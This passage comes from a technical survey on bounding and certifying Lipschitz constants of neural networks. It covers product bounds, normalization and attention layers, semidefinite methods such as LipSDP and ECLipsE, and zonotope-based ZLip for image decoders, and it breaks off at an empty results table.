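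Small errors in the layer estimates compound with depth. Suppose each of 20 layers has one singular value of 2 and 511 singular values of 1.9, and the starting vector has equal parts of every singular direction. After five rounds, the estimate for each layer is about 1.90, which is 5% too low. The product over 20 layers is then too low by a factor of 2.8. In an ordinary network, the product bound is often so loose that the final number still exceeds the true constant, but this isn't guaranteed. A network designed to make the product bound tight lacks this slack, so the same error can put the final number below the true constant.

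There are several repairs:

- Brau and colleagues mention computing the singular values exactly, which is slower but feasible for a finished network. For a convolution, the Fourier method reduces this to many small matrices.
- Choose a number t slightly above the power-iteration estimate and check that t²I − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalues. If so, the spectral norm is at most t.
- Approach the norm from above. The trace of (WᵀW)ᵐ is the sum of the singular values raised to the power 2m, so its 2m-th root is never below the largest one. With 512 singular values and m = 64, which takes six matrix squarings, the result is at most 5% too high. In the example it is 2.01.

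A strict proof also needs an allowance for rounding error.

### Two networks with a product bound of 2

Two networks each have one input, two hidden ReLUs and one output. Both have first-layer weights (1, −1), so their hidden values are relu(x) and relu(−x). The first network has output weights (1, 1) and computes |x|, while the second has output weights (1, −1) and computes x. Both functions have Lipschitz constant 1, but the product bound is 2 for both networks because each weight matrix has spectral norm √2.

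Let dᵢ be 1 when ReLU i is on and 0 when it is off. The slope of the first network is d₁ − d₂, which lies between −1 and 1. The product bound has an extra factor because the first layer moves the hidden values along (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the direction the output layer responds to most, (1, 1).

The slope of the second network is d₁ + d₂. The directions its layers stretch most are perfectly aligned, but the slope never reaches 2 because no input turns both ReLUs on at once. To find the true constant, a method must account for which combinations of ReLUs can be on together. Semidefinite programming, covered in the next section, gives a bound of 1 for |x| but still gives 2 for x.

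Scaman and Virmaux's SeqLip method uses the misalignment of directions to tighten the product bound. As Luo and colleagues explain, it multiplies the bound by a factor for each pair of neighbouring layers. The factor is the largest absolute value of Σ tᵢuᵢvᵢ with every tᵢ between 0 and 1. Here u is the unit direction in which the first layer's output moves most, and v is the unit direction to which the next layer responds most. SeqLip also corrects for the smaller singular values, which the toy networks do not have. For those networks, the factor is 1/2 for |x| and 1 for x, so SeqLip gives bounds of 1 and 2 respectively. For random directions in many dimensions, the factor approaches 1/π. If one singular value dominated in each layer of a ten-layer network, misalignment alone would then make the product bound about π⁹, or 30,000, times too large. This is only a rough guide, because trained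 layers are not independent.

### Biases and scale

The product bound also ignores biases. For example, relu(x) − relu(x) is always 0, while relu(x) − relu(x − 1) rises with slope 1 between 0 and 1. The two networks differ only in one bias, so both have a product bound of 2. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in wider networks, changing only the biases can move the true Lipschitz constant from zero to a value proportional to the width, while the product bound stays fixed. It also gives the example of y = relu(1000x) and z = relu(−1000y), where the second unit never switches on, so z is always 0, but the product bound is a million.

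Another source of looseness, the scaling of hidden units, is easier to remove. Since relu(cx) = c·relu(x) for positive c, we can multiply a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by c and divide its outgoing weights by c without changing the function. Rescaling one unit of the network for |x| by c = 100 raises the product bound from 2 to about 100, but well-chosen scales can lower the bound. Kuang and colleagues optimised the scales of a three-layer network trained on MNIST digits, which reduced its bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. A semidefinite method gave a tighter bound of 17.88 but took almost five minutes.

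### Normalization layers in an image decoder

These remedies don't help much with the normalization layers of a modern image decoder. Layer normalization and group normalization take a group of features, subtract their mean and divide by

s = √(variance + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They then apply learned scales, which we can take to be 1 here. Because the network recomputes the mean and variance for every input, the layer is nonlinear.

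A small change that leaves the mean and variance the same is scaled by 1/s. A change that only spreads the features further apart is scaled by ε/s³, which is never more than 1/s. The worst-case slope is therefore 1/√ε, which occurs when all features in the group are equal. This is about 316 for ε = 10⁻⁵ and 1,000 for ε = 10⁻⁶. Batch normalization avoids this problem after training because it then uses a stored variance, which makes it a fixed linear map plus a bias.

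If a residual block's inner network has two normalization layers with ε = 10⁻⁶, two Swish activations and two convolutions of norm 1, its product bound is 1,000² × 1.1², or about 1.2 million. Ten such blocks give a bound of about 7 × 10⁶⁰. Two 256 × 256 colour images with pixels between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 443, so this bound is vacuous for any latent step longer than about 10⁻⁵⁸.

The true constant is probably far smaller. A slope near 1,000 requires almost identical features, with a standard deviation of about 0.001 or less, and a normalization layer's output for a group of d features has length at most √d. A useful bound for such a decoder therefore has to be local. If we can prove that every group's standard deviation stays above 0.5 for all codes in a region, each normalization layer has slope at most 2 there.

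### Attention on bounded inputs

Many image decoders also contain attention layers. Attention treats the feature vector at each image position as a token, so a 32 × 32 feature map has 1,024 tokens. For tokens x₁, …, xₙ, the output at position i is

V Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ xⱼ,

where the weights Pᵢⱼ come from applying softmax to the scores xᵢᵀAxⱼ over all j, and A and V are learned matrices.

Kim and colleagues proved that dot-product self-attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant. Suppose each token is a single number and the score is xᵢxⱼ. If xᵢ = 0, all its scores are 0 and its output is the plain average of the tokens. Increasing xᵢ slightly shifts weight towards larger tokens, and the output changes at a rate equal to the variance of the tokens plus 1/n. For the tokens 0, R and −R, the rate is (2R² + 1)/3, which is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. Adding biases to the scores does not generally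 make the constant finite.

The constant is finite if every token has length at most R. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that it is then at most

√3 ‖V‖ (‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n)^½.

For fixed R, this grows like √n. The reason is that all n positions may attend to the same token. A change in that token then appears in all n outputs, and their combined Euclidean change is √n times as long. Castin and colleagues also give a bound that does not depend on n,

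‖V‖ (1 + 3‖A‖R²) e^(2‖A‖R²),

but it grows exponentially with R².

The bound of Yudin and colleagues uses the attention weights themselves. For the matrix X whose rows are the tokens, they prove that the Jacobian norm is at most

‖V‖ (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖² ‖A‖ m),

where m is the largest norm of the softmax Jacobian over all positions. This m is never above 1/2 and can be much smaller. For a position that gives one token weight 0.98 and no other more than 0.01, their softmax bound is 0.98 × 0.03, or about 0.03. It is also small if attention is spread evenly over many tokens. In a large vision transformer, their estimate of the softmax Jacobian norm was only 3.5% too high on average.

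This formula applies to a single input X, so a guarantee for a region must use the formula's largest value in that region. If nothing is known about the attention weights, ‖P‖ can be as large as √n, ‖X‖² as large as nR² and m as large as 1/2, which gives the bound ‖V‖(√n + n‖A‖R²). The table compares the three bounds for 1,024 tokens and ‖V‖ = 1.

| ‖A‖R² | Castin and colleagues, with n | Castin and colleagues, without n | Yudin and colleagues, worst case |
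|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 124 | 30 | 1,056 |
| 10 | 1,110 | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ | 10,272 |
| 100 | 11,087 | 2 × 10⁸⁹ | 102,432 |

The last row is probably the most realistic. Castin and colleagues measured a related quantity, at most ‖A‖R², in the language models BERT and GPT-2 and found values of about 100 to 1,000. They also prove a lower bound of √(n − 1)/2, or about 16 for 1,024 tokens, when V is the identity and a condition that held in those models is met. This confirms the growth with √n, but the upper bound could still be hundreds of times too large. On real text, the local constant of BERT's attention layers grew only like n^¼.

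Normalization before attention keeps the tokens within a fixed radius, so these bounds apply to real transformers. Castin and colleagues suggest bounding the normalization and attention layers together by rescaling the weights and setting R = 1. But this bounds only the attention layer. To bound both layers, the result must be multiplied by the slope of the normalization layer. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and the values in the last row of the table, the product is about 11 million.

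### Attention variants with a finite constant

Kim and colleagues restored a global Lipschitz constant by replacing the dot product with a negative squared distance, which gives distant tokens exponentially little weight. The queries and keys, the two projections of the tokens that the score compares, must share a weight matrix, because otherwise the layer is generally not Lipschitz. The Euclidean bound still grows like √n log n, but the ℓ∞ bound grows only like log n, because copying a change to many positions does not increase the largest single change.

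More recent designs mostly control the size of the inputs. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) considers attention as a function of its queries q, keys k and values v, which are the vectors being averaged. In norms based on root-mean-square size, it proves a bound of

max(1, ‖v‖ max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)),

which equals 1 for inputs of unit norm. The paper also divides GELU by its steepest slope, 1.1289, to give it constant 1. Residual connections need a similar change. The weighted average (1 − α)x + αφ(x) has constant at most 1 if φ does, so stacking many such blocks does not increase the bound. Brau and colleagues describe an earlier transformer, LipsFormer, that uses weighted shortcuts and also replaces layer normalization with a version that only subtracts the mean.

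*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) builds attention layers that resemble steps of gradient descent. A layer has Lipschitz constant 1 if the step size is within a range that depends on the set of allowed inputs. However, this constant applies only when one token moves and the context stays fixed. Changes to the context have a separate constant, which is finite but depends on the input set and the depth. In a decoder, a change to the latent code typically moves every token, so a guarantee has to include both constants.

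Another option is to avoid attention. *LipNeXt* (2026), a family of classifiers with up to a billion or more parameters, does so because attention "lacks straightforward Lipschitz control". Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. (The section on training a network whose constant is set in advance covers layers built to have constant 1.)

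### Why exact computation is hard

Computing the exact constant would avoid all this looseness, but the NP-hardness result of Scaman and Virmaux already covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer. We can see why by turning a known hard problem into such a network. Let

f(x) = relu(v₁·x) + … + relu(vₙ·x),

where the vectors vᵢ are linearly independent. Every combination of ReLUs is then on for some input, so the squared Lipschitz constant is the largest value of ‖Σ dᵢvᵢ‖² over all 2ⁿ choices of zeros and ones for the dᵢ.

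For any graph with n nodes, the vectors can be chosen so that vᵢ·vⱼ is −1 if nodes i and j share an edge and 0 otherwise, and ‖vᵢ‖² is the number of edges at node i plus 1/(2n). Then, for any choice of the dᵢ, ‖Σ dᵢvᵢ‖² is the number of edges between the nodes with dᵢ = 1 and the other nodes, plus at most 1/2. Squaring the Lipschitz constant and rounding down therefore gives the largest number of edges that any division of the nodes into two groups can cut. Finding this number is the max-cut problem, which is NP-hard.

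Exact solvers must therefore take exponential time in the worst case, unless P = NP. Luo and colleagues describe Jordan and Dimakis's solver LipMIP, which uses integer programming to find exact constants in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. Kuang and colleagues list others that use quadratic integer programs or branch-and-bound, which repeatedly splits the problem and discards parts that cannot contain the maximum.

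Whether exact methods are feasible depends mainly on how many ReLUs can switch within the region. If none can, the network is linear there and a single spectral norm gives the exact constant. If 30 can, there are up to about a billion combinations of on and off states. Fewer of these combinations can occur when the latent space is low-dimensional. One hidden layer of 100 ReLUs has at most 5,051 combinations if the latent code has two coordinates, but up to about 7 × 10²⁰ if it has 20. Solvers can skip many of these, but a single 256 × 256 feature map with 64 channels has 4.2 million activations. Exact computation is therefore realistic for small networks and for regions where few ReLUs switch, but not for a full image decoder over a large region.

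## Tighter bounds by semidefinite programming

The product bound uses only the fact that an activation function's slope is at most 1 in absolute value. ReLU, tanh and sigmoid also never have a negative slope. In the earlier network for |x|, the slope d₁ − d₂ could reach 2 if activations could have slope −1, but it can't exceed 1 if both slopes lie between 0 and 1. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues used this extra fact to build LipSDP in their 2019 paper *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*.

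### From slopes to a matrix inequality

Suppose two inputs to an activation function differ by v, and the outputs differ by h. If the slope always lies in [0, 1], then h = sv for some s between 0 and 1, so

h(v − h) = s(1 − s)v² ≥ 0.

Now take a network with one hidden layer, first-layer weights W₁ and output weights W₂. If two inputs to the network differ by a vector d, the inputs to the hidden units differ by W₁d. Let h be the vector of changes in the hidden units' outputs. The network's output then changes by W₂h. LipSDP multiplies the inequality for each hidden unit i by 2λᵢ, where the multiplier λᵢ is any nonnegative number, and adds up the results:

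S = 2hᵀΛ(W₁d − h) ≥ 0,

where Λ is the diagonal matrix of the multipliers. To prove that the network has Lipschitz constant at most L, it is enough to find multipliers for which

‖d‖² − ‖W₂h‖²/L² − S ≥ 0 for all vectors d and h.

For changes that the network can actually produce, S is nonnegative, so ‖d‖² − ‖W₂h‖²/L² is nonnegative too, which means that ‖W₂h‖ ≤ L‖d‖.

The left-hand side is a quadratic form in d and h. With t = 1/L², its matrix has the blocks

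| | d | h |
|---|---|---|
| **d** | I | −W₁ᵀΛ |
| **h** | −ΛW₁ | 2Λ − tW₂ᵀW₂ |

The condition holds exactly when this matrix is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. Every entry depends linearly on the unknowns, t and the multipliers. LipSDP maximises t, which minimises L, subject to this condition. This is a semidefinite program, which optimises a linear function of some unknowns while keeping a matrix that depends linearly on them positive semidefinite. The problem is convex, so a solver can find the global optimum in polynomial time.

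This is consistent with the NP-hardness of computing the exact constant, because the optimal L is only an upper bound. It can be larger than the true constant because the condition must hold for all d and h, including combinations that no pair of inputs produces. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) shows that a suitable choice of multipliers gives exactly the product bound, so the optimal L is never larger than that bound.

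### The two toy networks solved by hand

The network for |x| has first-layer weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, 1). With both multipliers equal to 1 and L = 1, the quadratic form is

d² − (h₁ + h₂)² − 2d(h₁ − h₂) + 2h₁² + 2h₂² = (d − h₁ + h₂)².

A square is never negative, so LipSDP certifies a bound of 1, which is the exact constant.

The network for x has the same first layer but output weights (1, −1). With both multipliers equal to 1/2 and L = 2, the quadratic form is

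d² − (h₁ − h₂)²/4 − d(h₁ − h₂) + h₁² + h₂² = (d − (h₁ − h₂)/2)² + (h₁ + h₂)²/2,

which is again nonnegative. This certifies a bound of 2, the same as the product bound.

No choice of multipliers gives a bound below 2 for this network. If h₁ = d and h₂ = −d, as if both ReLUs were on, each hidden unit's inequality holds with equality, so S = 0 for any multipliers. The output changes by h₁ − h₂ = 2d, and the quadratic form becomes d² − 4d²/L², which is negative for any L below 2. In the real network, the two ReLUs are never on together, but the inequalities constrain each unit separately and so do not rule this case out.

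### Why the multiplier matrix must be diagonal

The original paper also allowed some multiplier matrices with entries off the diagonal. It reasoned that all units share the same activation function, so an inequality should also hold for the difference between two units:

(h₁ − h₂)((v₁ − v₂) − (h₁ − h₂)) ≥ 0.

The inequality holds if v₁ and v₂ are the inputs to two units at one network input, and h₁ and h₂ are their outputs. But LipSDP needs it to hold when they are the changes in those quantities between two network inputs, and then it can fail. In the earlier example, relu(x) − relu(x − 1), the inputs to the two units always change by the same amount, so v₁ = v₂ and the inequality becomes −(h₁ − h₂)² ≥ 0. That would force h₁ = h₂ and certify a Lipschitz constant of 0, when the true constant is 1.

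Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, credit the correction to Pauli, Koch and colleagues, who published a counterexample in 2021. The two versions with diagonal multipliers remain valid. LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier per unit, and LipSDP-Layer has one per layer, which makes it faster but less accurate. The third version, LipSDP-Network, does not give certified upper bounds. The same problem affects Chordal-LipSDP, a variant that exploits the zeros in the matrix. According to Xu and Sivaranjani, it is valid only when its parameter τ is 0.

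### Splitting a deep network into a chain

For a deeper network, LipSDP stacks the changes in all the layers into one vector and requires one matrix to be positive semidefinite. With n hidden layers of m units, the matrix has about nm rows and the program has about nm unknowns. Xu and Sivaranjani estimate that the solving time grows as n⁴m⁴. In their tests with 40 units per layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 30 seconds for 20 layers and 499 seconds for 50 layers, and did not finish within 15 minutes for 75 layers.

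Each activation inequality involves only two neighbouring layers, so most of the large matrix is zero. ECLipsE uses this structure to replace the matrix with a chain of small ones. Kuang and colleagues explain the chain as a way of measuring changes differently at each layer. Suppose we measure the squared size of a change d in one layer's output as dᵀMd, for some positive definite matrix M. If the next layer has weights W and multipliers Λ, its activation inequalities give

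2hᵀΛh ≤ 2hᵀΛWd ≤ dᵀMd + hᵀΛWM⁻¹WᵀΛh,

where the second step completes the square. Rearranging gives

hᵀM′h ≤ dᵀMd, with M′ = 2Λ − ΛWM⁻¹WᵀΛ.

The change in the next layer, measured with M′, is therefore no larger than the change in the previous layer, measured with M. The chain starts with the identity matrix, which gives ordinary Euclidean length, and repeats this step for each hidden layer. L² is then the largest eigenvalue of WM⁻¹Wᵀ, where W holds the output weights and M is the last matrix in the chain. For the |x| network with multipliers of 1, M′ is the 2 × 2 matrix of ones, so hᵀM′h = (h₁ + h₂)², which equals the squared change in the output.

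The chain does not loosen the bound, but ECLipsE can, because it chooses the multipliers one layer at a time, while LipSDP chooses them all together. At each layer, ECLipsE solves a small semidefinite program that makes M′ as large as possible relative to the next layer's weights. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, uses a single multiplier per layer, λ = 1/σ, where σ is the largest eigenvalue of WM⁻¹Wᵀ. The estimated time falls to nm⁴ for ECLipsE and nm³ for ECLipsE-Fast. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) points out that memory use does not grow with depth, because the algorithm keeps only a few matrices at a time.

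The table shows some of the results that Xu and Sivaranjani obtained on a laptop. The networks have random weights, four inputs and one output.

| Network | Product bound | LipSDP-Neuron | ECLipsE | ECLipsE-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 layers, 80 units each | 4.02 | 3.08 in 303 s | 3.08 in 28 s | 3.54 in 0.05 s |
| 50 layers, 40 units each | 260.8 | 137.0 in 499 s | 137.4 in 28 s | 191.7 in 0.04 s |
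| 100 layers, 100 units each | 95.3 | none within 15 min | 57.7 in 189 s | 74.6 in 0.19 s |

ECLipsE's bounds were within about 1% of LipSDP-Neuron's wherever both finished, so choosing the multipliers layer by layer loosens the bound only slightly. But the improvement over the product bound is modest and shrinks as the layers get wider. For 50-layer networks, ECLipsE's bound was 38% of the product bound with 20 units per layer, 72% with 100 and 77% with 200. With 300 units, it did not finish within 30 minutes. ECLipsE-Fast took 16 seconds with 1,000 units per layer, but its bound was 91% of the product bound.

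In these tests, an older method called CPLip reported the smallest bounds on small networks, but its figures may be too low. They are half of LipSDP-Layer's, up to rounding, on every network where both methods finished, which suggests that the software is missing a factor of two. LipDiff, which turns the semidefinite program into an eigenvalue problem suited to graphics processors, gave bounds between 5 times and 2.6 million times the product bound on 50-layer networks.

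Solvers also stop at a finite tolerance, so the multipliers they return may slightly violate the matrix inequality. For the chain, any positive multipliers that keep every M positive definite give a valid bound, so we can fix this by recomputing L from the solver's multipliers.

### Bounds from a formula

ECLipsE-Fast's choice of λ = 1/σ is only one option. Syed and Hu prove that λ = c/σ also gives a valid bound for any c between 0 and 2. The toy networks show why no single c is best. Here σ = 2, and working through the chain gives

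L² = 2/c for |x|, and L² = 2/(c − c²/2) for x.

With c = 1, the bounds are 1.41 for |x| and 2 for x. Raising c to 1.9 improves the bound for |x| to 1.03 but worsens the bound for x to 4.59. Since each evaluation takes little compute, Syed and Hu suggest trying many values of c and keeping the smallest bound.

They also derive formulas that give each unit its own multiplier. ECLipsE-GC replaces σ with the sum of the absolute values in the unit's row of WM⁻¹Wᵀ, which avoids computing a largest eigenvalue at each hidden layer. ECLipsE-Shift treats the diagonal of that matrix separately. For a three-layer MNIST classifier with 100 units per layer, ECLipsE-Shift lowered ECLipsE-Fast's bound from 18.79 to 17.32. For a random network with 100 layers of 100 units, ECLipsE-GC lowered it from 74.57 to 67.64. This seems to be the network in the last row of the table, for which ECLipsE reached 57.7 by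 solving semidefinite programs.

Power iteration underestimates eigenvalues, but the freedom to choose c also limits the effect of this error. Underestimating σ at a hidden layer has the same effect as increasing c, so the bound stays valid as long as the increased c is below 2. The eigenvalue at the last step gives L directly, so it needs a proven upper bound.

### Scaling and biases

Rescaling the hidden units can achieve part of the gain from semidefinite programming. In the last section's MNIST comparison by Kuang and colleagues, rescaling alone achieved 54% of the improvement that ECLipsE, the semidefinite method, made over the product bound. LipSDP-Neuron does not need the rescaling because its separate multipliers can compensate for any scale, but LipSDP-Layer has too few multipliers to do this. Kuang and colleagues add that the gap between ECLipsE and the rescaled product bound almost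 disappears for some networks, such as those trained with an adaptive optimizer.

A more serious limitation is that LipSDP, like the product bound, ignores biases, so its bound has to cover the worst possible ones. For example, if 100 ReLUs each receive x plus a bias, and their outputs are added with alternating signs, LipSDP gives a bound of 50 for any biases, and the product bound is 100. The true constant is 50 if the biases alternate between 1 and −1, but 0 if they are all equal. Kuang and colleagues point out that this looseness can compound from layer to layer. They cite an October 2026 paper by Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler that reduces such problems by combining semidefinite programming with an exponential-time algorithm.

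### Using the input region

Biases do matter if the input is confined to a region, because they help to determine which ReLUs can switch there. If the input to the network for x stays between 4 and 6, the first ReLU is always on and the second is always off, so their slopes are fixed at 1 and 0. With these slopes the bound is 1 instead of 2.

Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, apply this idea to a ball of inputs with a given centre and radius δ. For each layer, the algorithm takes these steps:

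1. Run the network at the centre of the ball to find the input to each unit. This step uses the biases.
2. Bound how far that input can move. For a unit with incoming weights w, the chain shows that it moves by at most δ√(wM⁻¹wᵀ).
3. Find the smallest slope α and the largest slope β of the activation function within that range.
4. Replace the inequality h(v − h) ≥ 0 with (h − αv)(βv − h) ≥ 0, and compute the next matrix in the chain.

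A narrower slope range never makes the optimal bound worse. If α = β for every unit in a layer, the layer is linear on the ball and the algorithm merges it with the next one. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) computes slope ranges from input bounds in a similar way, but uses them during training.

The slope bounds in step 3 must hold over the whole range. For tanh, the formula printed in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* uses the slope at whichever end of the range is closer to zero as the maximum. On the range from −1 to 2, that gives 0.42, but the slope at zero is 1. The paper's general definition is correct and gives a maximum of 1 whenever the range includes zero.

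The benefit depends strongly on the radius. For large balls, most units can still switch between their two slopes, and the local bound is close to the global one. Xu and Sivaranjani tested a random network with 30 layers of 128 leaky ReLUs, which have a small positive slope on negative inputs instead of 0. The product bound was 3.07 × 10¹⁰. The Jacobian norm at the centre of the ball gave a lower estimate of 0.0015. As the radius shrank from 5 to 1/3125, the certified bound fell by many orders of magnitude and approached the lower estimate. In the most accurate version of the algorithm, the sharpest drop came at a radius of 1/25.

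They also compared the method with LipSDP on random networks of 30 to 70 layers, with 60 to 120 units per layer, over a ball of radius 1. LipSDP could not process these networks whole within an hour, so they split each network into blocks of ten layers and multiplied the blocks' bounds. The two methods gave similar bounds on most of the networks, but on a few that were nearly flat over the ball, the local bound was more than 10⁷ or even 10⁹ times smaller. The gain was smaller on a trained MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 128 units, where local bounds gave certified radii that were on average 6.14 times those from the product bound.

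### The distance to a real decoder

These methods can handle a small fully connected decoder, such as an MNIST decoder with 20 latent coordinates, two hidden layers of 400 units and 784 outputs. The large output adds little computation because the output weights W enter the semidefinite program only through WᵀW, a 400 × 400 matrix. If a sigmoid follows the last layer, the bound is divided by four, because the sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4.

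Convolutional image decoders are much larger than the networks in these tests. The widest network tested had 1,000 units per layer, and only the formula-based version could handle it. The feature map mentioned at the end of the last section has 4.2 million units. Xu and Sivaranjani suggest writing a convolution as an ordinary dense layer, but the matrix M for that feature map would take about 70 terabytes in single precision. They leave more efficient treatments of convolutions and residual connections to future work, as does *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*. Other semidefinite methods handle convolutions layer by layer, but one of them, GLipSDP, failed on deep networks with more than 60 units per layer in the *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* tests.

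Swish, an activation function used in image decoders, also causes difficulty because its slope runs from about −0.1 to 1.1, which violates the original assumption that slopes lie in [0, 1]. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* allows other slope ranges [α, β], but its proof that each small program has a solution requires that α and β not have opposite signs. A Swish unit fails this condition if its input range includes both falling and rising parts of the curve.

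LipSDP's inequality applies to functions that act on each coordinate separately. Layer normalization, group normalization and the softmax in attention mix coordinates, so they need different inequalities. None of the ECLipsE papers covers these operations. Batch normalization is an exception, since we can merge it into the neighbouring weights after training. For a convolutional decoder without attention or input-dependent normalization, it is more practical to track the possible Jacobians over a small set of latent codes, as the next section describes.

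## Certifying an image decoder around a given latent code

Semidefinite programming can't handle most convolutional decoders, but set propagation can bound small ones. It starts from a region of latent codes, such as a box around one code, and computes for each layer a set that contains every value the layer can produce. ZLip, from Jordan and Dimakis's 2021 paper on generative models, uses this method. It takes seconds per code for decoders with thousands of outputs, but its bound is vacuous for some of them.

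### Why thousands of outputs are harder than one

Certifying a classifier only requires bounding the difference between two class scores, a single number. The Jacobian of that difference has one row, which backpropagation computes from one fixed starting vector. But an MNIST decoder has 784 outputs that can all change at once. Its Lipschitz constant from ℓ∞ to ℓ1 is the largest value of ‖J(z)ᵀu‖₁ over all codes z in the region and all vectors u with entries between −1 and 1 (see the section on measurement).

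The vector u has one entry per pixel. When each entry is the sign of the corresponding pixel change, the sum of the changes weighted by u equals their ℓ1 norm. The signs are unknown and have 2⁷⁸⁴ possible combinations, so ZLip propagates the whole set of vectors u backwards through the decoder in one pass. This also keeps the final result small, because each vector Jᵀu has only as many entries as the latent code.

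### Boxes and zonotopes

A box gives a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate. If a box has centre c and half-widths r, a layer Wx + b turns it into a box with centre Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The new box contains every possible output, but also many impossible ones, because the limits on each coordinate don't depend on the values of the others.

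A zonotope can. It is the set of all points

c + Ee, with every entry of e between −1 and 1,

where each column of the matrix E, called a generator, is a direction in which the set extends. A layer Wx + b maps this set exactly onto the zonotope with centre Wc + b and generators WE. Coordinate i ranges over cᵢ plus or minus the sum of |Eᵢⱼ| over j.

Activation functions do need an approximation. Suppose a ReLU's input x ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive. With λ = u/(u − l), the output always lies in a band between two parallel lines:

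λx ≤ relu(x) ≤ λx − λl.

The zonotope keeps the term λx and adds one new generator for the position within the band. For x between −1 and 1, this gives relu(x) = x/2 + 1/4 + e/4, where the new variable e also lies between −1 and 1.

For other activation functions, Jordan and Dimakis compute the band with the smallest height. They find where the gap between the upper and lower edges of the curve's convex hull is largest, and choose the band's slope to fit that point. For tanh on the range from 0 to 2, the band has slope 0.48 and height 0.28. An earlier rule, which uses the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends of the range, gives a band of height 0.82.

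### From a box of codes to a Lipschitz bound

The pseudocode that Jordan and Dimakis give for ZLip amounts to four steps:

1. Start with the box of latent codes, written as a zonotope, and pass it forward through the decoder. This gives a range for the input to every unit.
2. Convert each range into a range of slopes, as Xu and Sivaranjani do for their local bounds. A ReLU that can switch may have any slope from 0 to 1.
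3. Write the set of vectors u as a zonotope with centre 0 and one generator per output. Pass it backwards, multiplying by Wᵀ at each layer and by the possible slopes at each activation function.
4. Bound the largest ℓ1 norm in the zonotope that arrives at the latent code.

At each step, the computed set contains every value that can occur. The last set therefore contains every J(z)ᵀu, and the largest norm of any vector in it is a certified upper bound on ‖J(z)ᵀu‖.

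Step 3 needs a rule for multiplying an uncertain number y by an uncertain slope s. If s lies between α and β, and |y| is at most m, the rule is

sy = ((α + β)/2) y + ((β − α)/2) m e, with e between −1 and 1.

The first term keeps the dependence on y, and the second is a new generator that covers the uncertainty in s. When the slope is known, α = β and the second term disappears.

### The two toy networks again

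The earlier network for |x| adds the outputs of two hidden units, relu(x) and relu(−x). Let x range from −1 to 1, so that both ReLUs can switch. The network has one output, so u is a single number between −1 and 1. Backpropagation multiplies u by the output weights (1, 1) to get (u, u), then by the slopes to get (s₁u, s₂u), and finally by the first-layer weights (1, −1) to get s₁u − s₂u.

With boxes, s₁u and s₂u each range over [−1, 1], so the difference ranges over [−2, 2] and the bound is 2, the same as the product bound. With zonotopes, s₁u = u/2 + e₁/2 and s₂u = u/2 + e₂/2. The terms in u cancel, leaving (e₁ − e₂)/2, which gives an exact bound of 1 on the absolute value of the difference.

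For the network that computes x, the output weights are (1, −1) and the terms in u add instead of cancelling. The result is u + (e₁ − e₂)/2, so the bound is 2 although the true constant is 1. LipSDP gave the same two bounds for the same reason.

Zonotopes can give tighter or looser ranges than boxes. In the forward pass, they give the exact range [0, 1] for |x|, where boxes give [0, 2]. But for the network that computes x, they give [−1.5, 1.5], where boxes give the exact range [−1, 1], because the zonotope's band around a ReLU includes negative values that the box excludes. An implementation can compute both ranges for each unit and keep the tighter limits.

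### The largest norm in the final set

Step 4 is hard. The set of vectors u is symmetric about zero and every backward step preserves the symmetry, so the final zonotope has c = 0. Its largest ℓ1 norm is then the largest value of ‖Ee‖₁, which is the ℓ∞-to-ℓ1 norm of E. Computing this norm is the Grothendieck problem. Jordan and Dimakis prove that this problem is equivalent to maximising the ℓ1 norm over a zonotope, with a nonzero centre counted as one more column of E, and that both are NP-hard. A semidefinite relaxation replaces the unknown signs with unit vectors. It overestimates the answer by a factor of less than 1.783, but it can be slow.

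They also prove that a faster relaxation takes time proportional to the number of entries in E. If coordinate y of the zonotope ranges from l to u, |y| lies on or below the line that joins its values at l and u. Adding these lines over all coordinates gives a linear function, and maximising it over the zonotope only requires a sum of absolute values.

For a decoder, this relaxation is no better than enclosing the final zonotope in a box. Each coordinate y ranges over a symmetric interval [−m, m], so the line joining the endpoints of |y| is flat at height m. The bound is the sum of these heights, which equals the sum of |Eᵢⱼ| over the whole matrix. By Khinchine's inequality, a standard result on sums with random signs, this is at most √(2k) times the true maximum when the code has k coordinates. The factor is 6.3 for 20 coordinates and 14 for 100. With 20 coordinates, a computer can also find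 the exact maximum quickly by trying all 2²⁰ (about a million) vectors s of plus and minus ones and taking the largest value of ‖Eᵀs‖₁.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Jordan and Dimakis trained six VAEs and two GANs on MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 colour photographs. They compared ZLip with Fast-Lip, an older method that uses boxes in both directions and was the only other nontrivial method able to handle these decoders. Each region was a box of latent codes reaching 0.05 either way in every coordinate, centred on an encoded test image for the VAEs and on a random code for the GANs.

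The small, medium and big VAE decoders are fully connected, with 20, 50 and 100 latent coordinates and 600, 700 and 1,200 hidden units. The fully connected GAN has 1,792 hidden units, and DCGAN is a standard convolutional generator with four layers. The table gives average bounds from ℓ∞ to ℓ1, with ZLip's average time in brackets.

| Decoder | MNIST: ZLip | MNIST: Fast-Lip | Mean ratio | CIFAR-10: ZLip | CIFAR-10: Fast-Lip | Mean ratio |
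|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
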